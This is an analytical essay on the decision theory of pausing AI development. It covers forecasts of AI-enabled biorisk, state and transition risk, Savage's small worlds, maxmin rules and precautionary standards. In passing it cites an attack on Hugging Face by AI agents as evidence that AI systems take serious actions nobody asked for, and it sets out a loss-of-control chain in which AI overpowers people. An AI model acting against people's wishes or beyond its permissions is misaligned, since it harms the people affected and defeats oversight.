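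Forecasters expected sufficiently capable AI to substantially raise the risk of a deadly human-caused epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article reposted by WISH Pittsburgh. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that the median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could, for example, match a team of experts on a virology troubleshooting test.

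Such an epidemic would be terrible but usually wouldn't come close to ending civilization. If one in a hundred became a civilizational catastrophe (an invented figure), the increase of 1.2 percentage points would add about 0.012 percentage points a year to the background hazard. That is close to the superforecasters' yearly rate for extinction from all causes.

A pause might not be the best way to prevent that increase. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, forecasters expected the risk to return close to its original level if two measures were adopted together, one of which was screening customers and their orders for suspicious requests. Continuing AI development would add much less biological danger if governments adopted both measures. A pause without either measure would still leave people with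 whatever help current models provide.

Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, but these figures don't isolate AI's contribution. The panel's median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Many forecasters thought AI would make deception easier, and those who predicted the highest losses thought it favoured attackers over defenders. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was more direct evidence of what frontier systems can do, but one incident isn't enough to tell how often such attacks will happen or whether one could bring down essential services.

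Decisions by developers and governments are another kind of evidence. Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model from release, and some forecasters took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of the company's later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both decisions suggest serious concern, but neither comes with a probability that an analyst could use.

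An analyst also has to decide whether a pandemic that people start with AI's help counts towards the AI hazard or the background hazard. Growiec and Prettner focus on AI taking control, and acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the total. Either choice gives the same result, provided the analyst counts the pandemic once and includes it under the policy that makes it more likely.

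### Risks from waiting and risks from progress

Even with good estimates of these hazards, an analyst would need to know how the speed of progress affects them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk from transition risk. State risk, such as the danger of nuclear war in a world with nuclear weapons, depends on the level of technology and lasts as long as people remain at that level. Transition risk comes from developing something new, such as the first superintelligence, and ends if development ends.

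Let A be the level of technology, v the speed at which it rises, and δ(A) the yearly hazard at each level. For state risk:

Cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ [δ(A) / v] dA

Probability of survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

Moving through a dangerous stage of technological development twice as fast halves the time spent there, and so halves the risk. This holds even if the risk per year rises as technology advances, because society must pass through the same levels of technology either way. If progress never leads to safety, cumulative risk grows without limit and catastrophe is certain at either speed.

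A permanent halt keeps the yearly risk of catastrophe at its current level forever, so catastrophe eventually becomes certain too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine repeatedly resetting the world to 1924. Each decade might be safer than the present one, but people would have to survive the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again and again.

This is a strong argument against a permanent halt but a much weaker one against a ten-year pause. Using Ord's figure of 0.07% a year for dangers other than AI, catastrophe would come after about 1,400 years on average under a permanent halt, while a ten-year pause would add a risk of 0.7%. In an example from the paper with a starting hazard of 0.1% a year, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65%.

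Wealth can strengthen the case for speed, because richer people are willing to pay more for safety. The yearly hazard may then rise at first and fall later, a pattern known as a Kuznets curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth can increase the danger each year while reducing the number of dangerous years. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's early version of this argument tied risk to consumption, although technology seems to drive the most worrying dangers. In the 2024 model, the hazard rises with technology, and safety improves only because society gives up some consumption to reduce the hazard.

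For transition risk, the effect of speed depends on an exponent, ζ. If the yearly hazard is proportional to v^ζ, the risk of crossing a given stretch of technology is proportional to v^(ζ−1). Doubling the speed then has these effects:

| Exponent ζ | Yearly hazard | Total risk of the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Halves |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 2 | Quadruples | Doubles |

At an exponent of 1, each new technology is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Slowing down then reduces the total risk only if some technologies never arrive. An exponent above 1 seems more plausible for AI if safety researchers and governments need time to respond to each advance. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt.

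Real societies face both kinds of risk. Suppose the yearly state risk is s and the yearly transition risk is c·v², where c is a constant. The risk for each unit of progress is then:

(s + c·v²) / v = s/v + c·v

If the yearly transition risk rises with the square of the speed of AI progress, v, the total risk over a given amount of progress is smallest when v = √(s/c). Here s is the yearly risk that doesn't depend on speed, and c is the yearly transition risk at a speed of 1, which stands for rapid AI progress. If s is 0.07% and c is 0.21%, the safest speed is √(0.07/0.21), or just under 60% of the rapid pace. The exponent of 2 is only an assumption, but the example illustrates a general result from the newer version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high. *Strategy* (2PM,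 2026) quotes a passage adding that this rate may also be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

Good policy can make faster progress safer even when ζ is above 1. Once society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration in the 2024 model reduces risk if:

ζ < 1 + β / (γ − 1)

Here γ is risk aversion, and β measures how strongly the hazard falls when society gives up consumption. Both must be above 1, so when γ is 1.5, the limit on ζ is above 3. But the result assumes that policy responds optimally and that one safety measure can cover several experiments, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does. Protective equipment doesn't fit this assumption because every laboratory needs its own.

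These results are hard to apply to AI mainly because they concern the speed of technology as a whole, while a pause would slow one technology and let work on vaccines, disease monitoring and arms control continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognize that speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones may be safer than changing the pace of everything. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule regardless of other technology, and faster growth of the dangerous technology can turn a positive chance of survival into certain catastrophe. Frontier AI models are not purely protective or purely dangerous, however, since the same model could design either a vaccine or a pathogen.

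### Dangers that peak before superintelligence

The background hazard may also change sharply during a pause, depending on when the pause begins. Bostrom argues that AI systems just short of human-level general intelligence would at first be more likely to raise death rates than to lower them. They could spread the ability to make biological weapons, control swarms of armed drones, destabilize politics or increase the pressure for war. Medical advances would take longer to affect death rates because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach many people.

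A pause that begins after such systems arrive could therefore hold the world at an especially dangerous stage. In one case of his simpler timing model, a developer starts at an AI hazard of 50% and safety work reduces that hazard by 10% a year. Doubling the yearly death rate in this case shortens the best wait from about nine years to about four. In his more detailed model, where most safety progress comes early, the same doubling shortens the wait only modestly.

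A pause that begins before the dangerous systems exist would avoid these extra risks while it lasted, but researchers would not have the systems they most need to study.

He calculates that if a medical breakthrough made people confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. The breakthrough would reduce only ordinary mortality, so it would not make a 50-year pause any safer from nuclear war.

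### What has a measurement behind it

| Quantity | Basis |
|---|---|
| Risk of extinction from natural causes | An upper limit from historical and biological records |
| Accuracy of an AI tool for forecasting outbreaks | Measured against existing methods |
| Effect of mid-2025 AI on novices' laboratory work | Measured in one small trial |
| Cybercrime losses up to 2025 | Reported losses, with no separate figure for AI |
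| Chance of a catastrophic war or engineered pandemic | Expert judgement |
| AI hazard, now or after safety work | Expert judgement |
| Effect of the speed of progress on transition risk | An assumption in a model |
| Extra background hazard that a pause would cause | Inferred from forecasts that asked about something else |

The last quantity determines whether the wide framing changes the advice. Forecasters could at least estimate it directly if survey designers described a particular pause, including its length, its enforcement and the AI systems already in use, and asked for the chance of catastrophe from all causes with and without it.

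## Checking whether the ranking survives a finer description

An estimate of the other dangers is useful only once it is in a decision table, and the two-scenario table has no place for it. The table's only figure for a pause is 60, the value of the world carrying on as it is, but some of the futures that figure covers include a war or a pandemic that ends civilization. Savage found this problem in his own theory, because the results in a decision table are usually uncertain themselves. An analyst should therefore check whether the ranking stays the same when the table describes those results in more detail.

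### A result that is really a gamble

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, starts from an ideal in which a person makes one decision, how to live, after considering every possible policy and every way the world could turn out. He calls the setting of this fully detailed problem the grand world. He says the task, taken literally, is "utterly ridiculous", since nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way.

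People work with small worlds, which they create by ignoring distinctions. Suppose someone cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen. "The brown egg is rotten" then describes their small world completely, but it covers 2,048 different states of the whole dozen, because each of the other eleven eggs could be good or rotten.

In section 5.5 of the book, Savage shows that people simplify the results as well. A man called Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money. Owning the convertible is a gamble, even though this description treats all three results as certain. The car is fragile, which is worth putting up with only if Jones gets the long holiday he hopes for somewhere warm. He would also regret buying either car if someone in his family fell ill and he needed the money. In Savage's terms, a consequence in the small world is an act in the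 grand world.

"The world as it is goes on" is a gamble too. Suppose there is a 0.2 probability (an invented figure) that another catastrophe would end civilization during a pause, and that only safe advanced AI would prevent it. The paused world is worth 60 without the catastrophe and 0 with it, so its expected value is:

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 48

If the AI hazard is 0.45, proceeding is worth 0.55 × 100, or 55. Expected utility then gives these results:

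| Description of the paused world | Pausing | Proceeding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world goes on, worth 60 | 60 | 55 | Pause |
| Another catastrophe has probability 0.2 | 48 | 55 | Proceed |
| A pandemic has probability 0.12 and a nuclear war 0.08 | 48 | 55 | Proceed |
| The same, with equal chances of 40 and 80 if neither happens | 48 | 55 | Proceed |

Correcting the cell changes the advice, which then stays the same as more detail is added. The advice switches once the probability of the other catastrophe exceeds 8.3% (1 − 55/60).

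The analyst should check the value of proceeding in the same way, because correcting only one row can give the wrong answer. The figure of 55 assumes that safe AI would prevent every other catastrophe. If it prevented none, proceeding would be worth 0.8 × 55, or 44, and the pause would rank higher after all. Proceeding has the higher expected value only if safe AI would remove more than about 36% of the risk of other catastrophes.

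Expected utility is stable in this way because an average of averages, with the right weights, is the overall average. Let B be a coarse scenario that contains several finer ones. If the analyst values B at the average of what it contains, then:

Σ over B of P(B) · [ Σ over s in B of P(s | B) · u(a, s) ] = Σ over s of P(s) · u(a, s)

The two sides are equal because P(B) · P(s | B) is P(s). This property is called partition invariance, and the philosopher James Joyce argues that every reasonable theory of rational choice must have it. It guarantees that a correct summary stays correct under any finer description. But the analyst still has to estimate the other dangers, because getting from 60 to 48 requires the figure of 0.2.

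### Savage's test for a small world

Savage calls an adequate small world a microcosm. In a microcosm, a person's preferences satisfy Savage's seven postulates, which are consistency conditions. One of them is that which event a person chooses to bet on doesn't depend on the prize. The probabilities that these preferences imply must also match the person's probabilities in the grand world, and the value of each result must equal its expected value there.

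If a small world satisfies the postulates but may not meet the other requirements, Savage calls it a pseudo-microcosm. He proved, somewhat to his surprise, that the values are always right in a pseudo-microcosm. The probabilities may be wrong, however. Let g and h be two results, with h the better one, and let E stand for expected value in the grand world. The probability that the person's choices imply for an event B is:

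Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

This equals the true probability P(B) only if h's average advantage over g is the same when B happens as it is overall.

For example, suppose weak governments make both unsafe AI and war more likely. The other catastrophe has a probability of 0.31 if AI is unsafe and 0.11 if it is safe, so its overall probability is still 0.2. The paused world is then worth 41.4 if AI is unsafe and 53.4 if it is safe. Now suppose someone must choose between bets where winning means the world goes on and losing means extinction. A bet that wins if AI is unsafe is worth 0.45 × 41.4, or 18.6. A bet on a spinning pointer that wins with probability q is worth 48q, so the two bets are equally good when q is 0.388.

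An analyst who inferred beliefs from these choices would record an AI hazard of 39%, although the person believes it is 45%. The choices are consistent. In the original two-scenario table, where the threshold was 40%, this mistake would change the advice from pausing to proceeding.

Trying a different prize might expose the error. Savage showed that two prizes whose values never vary would be enough for a full check, but he admitted that the idea of such a prize depends on taking the grand world very seriously. Such a prize is hard to think of for AI, because almost anything a person could win is worth less if civilization ends. Forecasters who state their probabilities directly avoid this error, but traders in a prediction market on AI disasters might not.

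Savage thought people were unlikely to be taken in by a pseudo-microcosm, but he called the lack of a practical test "ground for caution". He was most confident about lotteries, where the numbers drawn are independent of how much the winner will enjoy a prize such as a car. As Mongin (2018) points out in *Bayesian Decision Theory and Stochastic Independence*, Savage's postulates establish only that a person has a unique set of probabilities, not that any two events are independent. An analyst who treats AI safety and the risk of war as independent therefore needs evidence about AI and war to support that assumption.

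Savage wrote that he was "unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds" and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience. He added that people agree about it a good deal in practice, but they don't agree about AI. Growiec and Prettner value the paused world very differently from Bostrom.

*Expected Utility Theory with "Small Worlds"* (Gyntelberg and Hansen, 2004) allows each small world its own probabilities but connects them through shared conditions, one of which is that a result that is certain must be worth the same in every small world. If an AI regulator valued the continuing world at 60 and a health ministry valued it at 48, both treating it as certain, they would violate this condition. Comparing their tables would at least show that one omitted something.

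The economists Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when people who are unaware of part of a problem would still make the choice they would make if they knew about all of it. They identify two conditions that are jointly sufficient. One is that the uncertainties people consider are independent of those they leave out. The other concerns how values combine. If v is the value of the part they consider and w the value of the part they leave out, the total must have the form:

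u = v + w + k · v · w

Here k is a constant, and 1 + k·v and 1 + k·w must both be positive. If k is 0, the two values simply add. Otherwise, multiplying by k and adding 1 gives:

1 + k · u = (1 + k · v) · (1 + k · w)

Whatever happens in the part left out, it multiplies every option by the same positive factor and so cannot change their order.

Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent". A gamma-ray burst that threatened both policies equally would come close to meeting them, since it would lower the value of each by the same proportion. A pandemic that safe AI would prevent does not meet them, because it reduces the value of pausing from 60 to 0 but leaves the value of a future with safe AI at 100. Where the conditions hold, Grant and Quiggin say, telling decision-makers about more possibilities only gives them more to calculate, but it may improve the decision where the conditions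 fail. Most of the dangers that matter to a pause are therefore worth mentioning to decision-makers.

### Maxmin under different descriptions

Maxmin also gives the same answer under every description if the analyst values each coarse scenario at the worst result it contains:

m(a, B) = min over s in B of u(a, s)

The policy's floor is then the same in the coarse table as in the fine one:

min over B of m(a, B) = min over s of u(a, s)

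Every fine scenario belongs to a coarse scenario whose value is no higher, so the floor in the coarse table cannot be above the floor in the fine one. Every value in the coarse table is also the value of some fine scenario, so the coarse floor cannot be below the fine one either. The two floors are therefore equal, however the analyst groups the scenarios.

For the paused world, this means entering 0, not 60 or 48. Both policies then have a worst case of 0, so maxmin cannot rank them, as in the four-scenario table.

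An analyst who wants a ranking might enter an average instead. The result depends on which uncertainty the analyst averages and which they split into separate columns. In the table below, the AI hazard is always 0.45 and the other catastrophe's probability 0.2, and the two are independent.

| Uncertainty averaged inside the cells | Columns | Floor for proceeding | Floor for pausing | Maxmin's choice |
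|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether another catastrophe happens | AI safe, AI unsafe | 0 | 48 | Pause |
| Whether AI is safe | Another catastrophe, none | 55 | 0 | Proceed |
| Both | One column | 55 | 48 | Proceed |
| Neither | All four combinations | 0 | 0 | Tie |

Supporters and opponents of a pause could each use maxmin on the same facts and get the answer they wanted. A supporter would average over wars and pandemics and take the worst case for AI, while an opponent would do the reverse. The supporter's method would be reasonable if the probability of the other dangers were well established and that of the AI hazard were not, but both estimates rest mainly on expert judgement.

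This is a serious dilemma for anyone using maxmin. If the cells contain typical results, the ranking depends on how the analyst describes the problem, but if they contain the worst results, the ranking disappears. The same would happen outside AI, because almost any policy, described in enough detail, could be followed by the end of civilization. Maxmin would then rank building a new bridge equal to not building one.

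One way out is to let the decision-maker choose where the description stops. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued for this because people have to set a horizon somewhere and treat what lies beyond it as irrelevant to the choice. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) object in *Risk writ large* that the advice would then change with the context, because details that people leave out of one decision often matter to them in another. A legislature might ignore nuclear war when it votes on an AI pause and then vote to fund missile defences a week later, but it would be hard to argue that nuclear war mattered only in the second vote.

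### The same trouble under a milder rule

Thoma and Weisberg were writing about risk-weighted expected utility, a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. It gives bad results extra weight but still takes account of their probabilities. The analyst lists a policy's possible results from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ, starts with the worst, and adds each improvement multiplied by an adjusted probability of getting at least that much:

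Value = u₁ + Σ from i = 2 to n of r(probability of at least uᵢ) · (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

Without the adjustment r, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's main example of a cautious adjustment is r(p) = p², which gives a 50% chance of an improvement a weight of 25%.

Suppose a gamble gives equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. Under this rule, its value is (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 5/9. An analyst could instead start by combining the two worst results into one. Together they amount to an even chance of 0 or 1, which the rule values at 1/4. The simplified gamble has a two-thirds chance of 1/4 and a one-third chance of 2, so its value is 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4, or 4/9. The value of the same gamble therefore depends on whether the analyst combines its results first.

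With the AI numbers, more detail can reverse the ranking twice. The expected values remain 48 for pausing and 55 for proceeding throughout, but the risk-weighted values change:

| Description | Pausing | Proceeding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused world worth 60 if it survives, safe AI worth 100 | 38.4 | 30.3 | Pause |
| The 60 becomes an even chance of 20 or 100 | 25.6 | 30.3 | Proceed |
| The 100 also becomes an even chance of 60 or 140 | 25.6 | 24.2 | Pause |

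Buchak answers that her theory applies only to the grand world, where each result specifies everything the person cares about. Thoma and Weisberg think this weakens the main evidence for the theory, a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, but Buchak's theory allows it, for example if the prizes of $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

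But a new millionaire can still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve of possible lives centred on its value. When the standard deviation is 0.2, the safe million is worth 0.887 and the gamble 0.900, so the theory now recommends the gamble. Narrower curves could restore the usual preferences, but a standard deviation of 0.1 means being almost certain that bad luck will never make a person's life worse by as much as $1 million would improve it. They also tried letting wealth protect people from bad luck, which worked only for very specific numbers. They acknowledge that other versions of the theory might do better.

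The 60 for the paused world is like the safe million. Both look certain only because the description stops before anything can go wrong.

### Bounded probabilities and the order of events

Putting bounds on the probabilities is the best reply to the dilemma about maxmin. Suppose the probability of the AI hazard is at most 0.45 and the probability of another catastrophe is at most 0.2. The lowest expected utilities are then 55 for proceeding and 48 for pausing, so maxmin expected utility ranks proceeding higher. Dividing the other catastrophe into a pandemic and a war doesn't change these values or the ranking, as long as the combined probability of the two is still at most 0.2.

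A difficulty remains when events happen in stages. The AI researcher estimated a 2% chance of another catastrophe during a ten-year pause and a 12% AI hazard after it. The epidemiologist's estimates were 14% and 3%. Suppose the government could also decide after the pause never to launch the AI, and that never launching is worth 0.9 if a successful launch is worth 1.

| Plan | AI researcher | Epidemiologist | Lowest value |
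|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, then launch | 0.862 | 0.834 | 0.834 |
| Pause, then never launch | 0.882 | 0.774 | 0.774 |

At the start, the rule favours launching after the pause, and the epidemiologist's estimate of that plan is the lowest. Ten years later, if there has been no catastrophe, a launch is worth 0.88 by the AI researcher's estimate and 0.97 by the epidemiologist's. The AI researcher's estimate is now the lowest, and it is below the 0.9 value of never launching, so the rule favours never launching. The government would abandon its plan even though nothing unexpected had happened.

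Epstein and Schneider (2003) found the exact conditions that prevent such reversals. The set of probabilities must be rectangular, meaning it contains every combination of one belief about an earlier stage with another about what follows. The decision-maker must also update each belief in the set by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. If both conditions hold, working out the worst case stage by stage gives the same answer as working it out for the whole plan at once. Otherwise, the decision-maker's later choices can conflict with the original plan. The guarantee covers only the order of events the analyst assumed, so it could fail if important safety results arrived earlier than expected.

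In the example, a rectangular set also includes a belief that combines the epidemiologist's 14% with the AI researcher's 12%. This belief reduces the lowest value of pausing and then launching to 0.86 × 0.88, or 0.757. Never launching keeps its lowest value of 0.774, so it now ranks higher both before and after the pause.

The drawback of this consistency is that a belief neither expert holds changes the advice. Proceeding at once has a lowest value of 0.800, so it ranked below pausing and then launching when that plan was worth 0.834. With the larger set, it ranks above both plans that involve a pause. The extra belief is not absurd, though, because it combines the epidemiologist's estimate of pandemic risk with the AI researcher's estimate of AI risk, and each is presumably the better judge of that risk.

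Plain maxmin never has this conflict, because the set of all probability assignments already contains every combination. Its recommendations stay consistent across stages, but only because both policies remain tied at zero.

The economist Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, makes a deeper objection to using sets of probabilities. As he reads Savage, a person begins with gut feelings, imagines what she would believe after every possible course of events, and adjusts her answers until they are consistent. This work produces her initial probabilities, and Bayes' rule merely saves her from remembering all the answers. She can finish the work only in a small world, which *Making decisions in large worlds* describes as one where it is always feasible to look before you leap. Binmore sees no reason why someone who cannot finish it should be left with a tidy set of probabilities.

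Savage's warning against applying his theory outside small worlds was somewhat milder than Binmore suggests. Binmore quotes him as calling this "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous", but in the book those phrases describe the demand to plan for everything in advance, which Savage nevertheless made the subject of his theory. The objection to sets of probabilities doesn't depend on his warning.

Binmore proposes that after a surprise, a person should keep the old probabilities for the old events and set only lower and upper limits on the probability of each new event. Suppose an analyst has given other catastrophes a probability of 0.2 and then realizes that safe AI would prevent only some of them. The preventable ones could have any probability from 0 to 0.2, so the chance that proceeding turns out well is between 0.44 and 0.55. Binmore would judge the policy by a weighted average of these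 two limits. With equal weights, proceeding is worth 49.5 and pausing 48, but pausing ranks higher if the upper limit gets less than about 36% of the weight. The method can rank the policies without a single probability for each new event, but someone still has to choose the weights.

### Lists that are too coarse and lists that are incomplete

All these checks assume that the finer scenarios fall within the coarse ones. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, distinguishes two ways a list can fall short. For a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island, the list is too coarse if it treats a tsunami as a single possibility, whatever direction it comes from, and incomplete if the planner hasn't thought of tsunamis at all. Savage made the same distinction between neglecting differences among states and ignoring some states outright.

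The two-scenario table could have either fault. If "AI is safe" covers every future in which AI is safe, including those with a nuclear war, the column is too coarse and the analyst should correct the 60. If it covers only the ones without a nuclear war, the 60 is correct, but the list of scenarios is incomplete and the table needs more columns.

Dietrich sets out six axioms about preferences and proves that anyone who satisfies them will keep the old probabilities in the same proportions to one another after becoming aware of new scenarios. Suppose the original columns have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the analyst decides that the missing scenarios have a combined probability of 0.2. The original figures shrink to 0.44 and 0.36. If pausing is worth 0 in all the new scenarios, its expected value is 0.8 × 60, or 48, the same as when the analyst corrected the coarse column. But Dietrich's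 rule does not determine the 0.2, which the analyst has to choose.

Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, calls it option uncertainty when a policy has no single definite result in a given scenario, and state space uncertainty when the list of scenarios is incomplete. She distinguishes both from ambiguity, where a person cannot settle on one set of probabilities. Savage would turn option uncertainty into extra scenarios. He says a cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil an omelette should list both possibilities alongside the two possible states of the egg.

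Drechsler also shows that people who dislike option uncertainty and see no uncertainty in the status quo tend to favour the status quo. A table with 60 in both of the pause's cells likewise treats the paused world as certain, so anyone who regards a pause as the status quo has a particular reason to check that figure.

For maxmin, a list that is too coarse differs from one that is incomplete mainly in how an analyst can repair it. The analyst can repair a coarse list by valuing every cell at its worst result, which gives the correct floor without describing each finer scenario. This doesn't work for an incomplete list, because no cell contains the missing result. The analyst has to add new scenarios, which is possible only for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

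## Deciding which scenarios to admit

Somebody can always think of another danger, and adding one can change what a maxmin rule recommends. An analyst therefore needs a standard for admitting scenarios, and should choose it before seeing the recommendation.

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson divided precautionary principles into three parts: how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what people should do about it. A set of notes called *Precautionary Principle* ranks standards of evidence from weak to strong. The weakest requires only that the harm be possible. The others require, in order, a non-negligible probability, a prediction from a model, and a prediction from a well-understood scientific mechanism.

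### Five scenarios to test

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Four of them are useful test cases:

- **A permanent ban.** People put off the launch each time the date arrives, like a swimmer who keeps deciding not to get into cold water just yet. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single dominant developer or an international body controlled the timing.
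- **Repressive enforcement.** Governments build a strong control apparatus to enforce the pause, and the world becomes more totalitarian.
- **A burst of progress.** Hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause. When it ends, AI advances explosively, and people have had no practice in living with weaker systems.
- **Less careful developers.** The work continues in secret, or in countries that refuse to cooperate.

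The scenario to set against these is that developers proceed and people lose control of AI.

Suppose the pause is worldwide and lasts until developers can show that advanced AI is safe. If it works as intended, the worst result is that they never do, and the world carries on at a value of 60. A permanent ban is also worth 60, since the pause in the two-scenario table was permanent. Repressive enforcement is worth 20 (an invented figure). The last two pause failures are worth 0 if they end in unsafe AI that kills everyone. Loss of control after proceeding is also worth 0. The list leaves out dangers that neither policy affects, because including even one would produce a tie.

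A pause of fixed length would have a floor of 0 from the start. Developers would launch a system when the pause ended, and any evidence that people could lose control of AI today would still apply then, unless safety work had removed the danger.

### Possible or realistic

The weakest standard admits any scenario that nobody can rule out. Manson called the resulting rule the "catastrophe principle" and objected that it supports opposite policies. For example, under this rule governments should ban greenhouse gases at once because the gases might cause a catastrophic rise in temperature, but they should also not ban them because a ban might lead to an economic crisis, a world war and a nuclear holocaust.

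Pascal's wager has the same problem. Pascal argued that believing in God is prudent because the possible reward is infinite, and critics replied that some other god might punish that belief.

All five AI scenarios are possible, so both policies have a worst-case value of 0. This tie is insecure, because an analyst who admits scenarios merely because they are possible must also admit fates worse than extinction, such as endless torture. Maxmin would then favour whichever policy's critics had imagined the less terrible worst case.

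Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic is meant to exclude such inventions, but "realistic" can mean more than one thing. If it means that informed people take the threat seriously, all five scenarios pass. Many AI researchers give at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and the early stages of the pause failures have precedents. Governments agreed in 1982 to halt commercial whaling, with a review due by 1990, and the halt is still in force. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning them.

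If "realistic" means that the whole sequence of events has happened before, no scenario that ends in human extinction can be admitted. The scenarios in which a pause fails also have only partial precedents. The whaling moratorium shows that a temporary halt can last for decades, but there is no precedent for a secret programme causing human extinction.

### Probable enough

A cut-off, such as ignoring every scenario with a probability below 1%, would be more definite. It would also allow ordinary activities, almost all of which carry some remote chance of disaster. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves impossibility results for two versions of the principle used as a decision rule. These results illustrate how hard it is to reconcile the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

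Suppose the probabilities are as follows. The 5% for loss of control matches the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and the other figures are invented.

| Scenario | Policy | Value | Probability under that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Proceeding | 0 | 5% |
| Permanent ban | Pausing | 60 | 10% |
| Repressive enforcement | Pausing | 20 | 0.5% |
| Burst of progress that ends in extinction | Pausing | 0 | 0.6% |
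| Less careful developers cause extinction | Pausing | 0 | 0.6% |

With a cut-off of 1%, only loss of control and the permanent ban remain. The worst-case values are then 0 for proceeding and 60 for pausing, so pausing is the maxmin choice.

A supporter of AI can evade this cut-off by splitting loss of control into ten routes of 0.5% each. None of them reaches 1%, so the floor for proceeding rises to 100 and maxmin favours proceeding. An opponent of the pause could also merge the last two rows into "a failed pause ends in unsafe AI", which has a probability of 1.2%. This merged scenario meets the cut-off, so the policies tie.

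The remedy is to apply the cut-off to results instead of scenarios. For a cut-off q, the adjusted floor is:

Floor at q = the smallest x for which P(the policy yields x or less) ≥ q

Banks use a similar measure, called value at risk, to describe possible losses. Splitting or merging scenarios no longer matters, because the formula adds up every route to the same result. But the advice still depends on q:

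| Cut-off q | Floor for proceeding | Floor for pausing | Maxmin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 2% | 0 | 60 | Pause |
| 6% | 100 | 60 | Proceed |

The policies tie at any cut-off up to 1.2%, pausing wins between 1.2% and 5%, and proceeding wins above 5%. These results differ only because the cut-off does, and there is no obvious reason to choose 2% over 1% or 6%. A cut-off also requires probabilities, which maxmin was supposed to do without. An analyst who can at least bound those probabilities would do better to use maxmin expected utility, because a small change in a probability then changes a policy's value only slightly.

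### Supported by a mechanism

The analyst could require a causal chain from the policy to the result, with evidence for every step, instead of a number. The chain for loss of control has four steps: developers build systems that can overpower people, the systems act against people's wishes, people fail to stop them, and everyone dies. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is evidence that AI systems can take serious actions nobody asked for. There is no comparable evidence for the last step.

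A burst of progress and a move to less careful developers both end in loss of control, so they require every step that loss of control does, plus at least one more. Evidence too weak to admit loss of control is therefore too weak to admit either of them. But the extra step doesn't necessarily make them less probable. If loss of control has a probability of 5% now, but a pause has a 50% chance of ending in a burst that raises it to 12%, the pause leads to extinction by that route with a probability of 6%.

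Repressive enforcement has many precedents within single countries, but none for an apparatus that covers the whole world. Of the five scenarios, only the permanent ban has evidence for nearly every step, because all it requires is that a temporary halt should go on being renewed. The standards then give these results:

| Standard | Scenarios that pass | Floor for proceeding | Floor for pausing | Maxmin's choice |
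|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare possibility | All five | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Realistic, meaning that informed people take it seriously | All five | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| At least 1% for each scenario as listed | Loss of control, permanent ban | 0 | 60 | Pause |
| Evidence for every step | Permanent ban | 100 | 60 | Proceed |

The last row is hard to accept because a standard that requires evidence for the final step of an extinction scenario would exclude every unprecedented catastrophe until it was too late to prevent it. A more sensible standard would require evidence only for steps that people could observe in advance, and careful argument for the rest. All five scenarios would probably meet that standard, because each has some precedent or early sign, and the result would again be a tie.

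The list also depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced global ban is especially likely to become permanent and might lead to a global totalitarian system, while looser enforcement would let work continue in secret or in the least cooperative states. To prevent a burst of progress as well, governments would have to restrict research on hardware and algorithms, which would take still more enforcement. If such a regime worked perfectly, its worst result would be repression, worth 20, and maxmin would rank it above proceeding. So unless repression is as bad as extinction, maxmin favours the most controlling pause available, which many people would see as a reason to distrust the rule.

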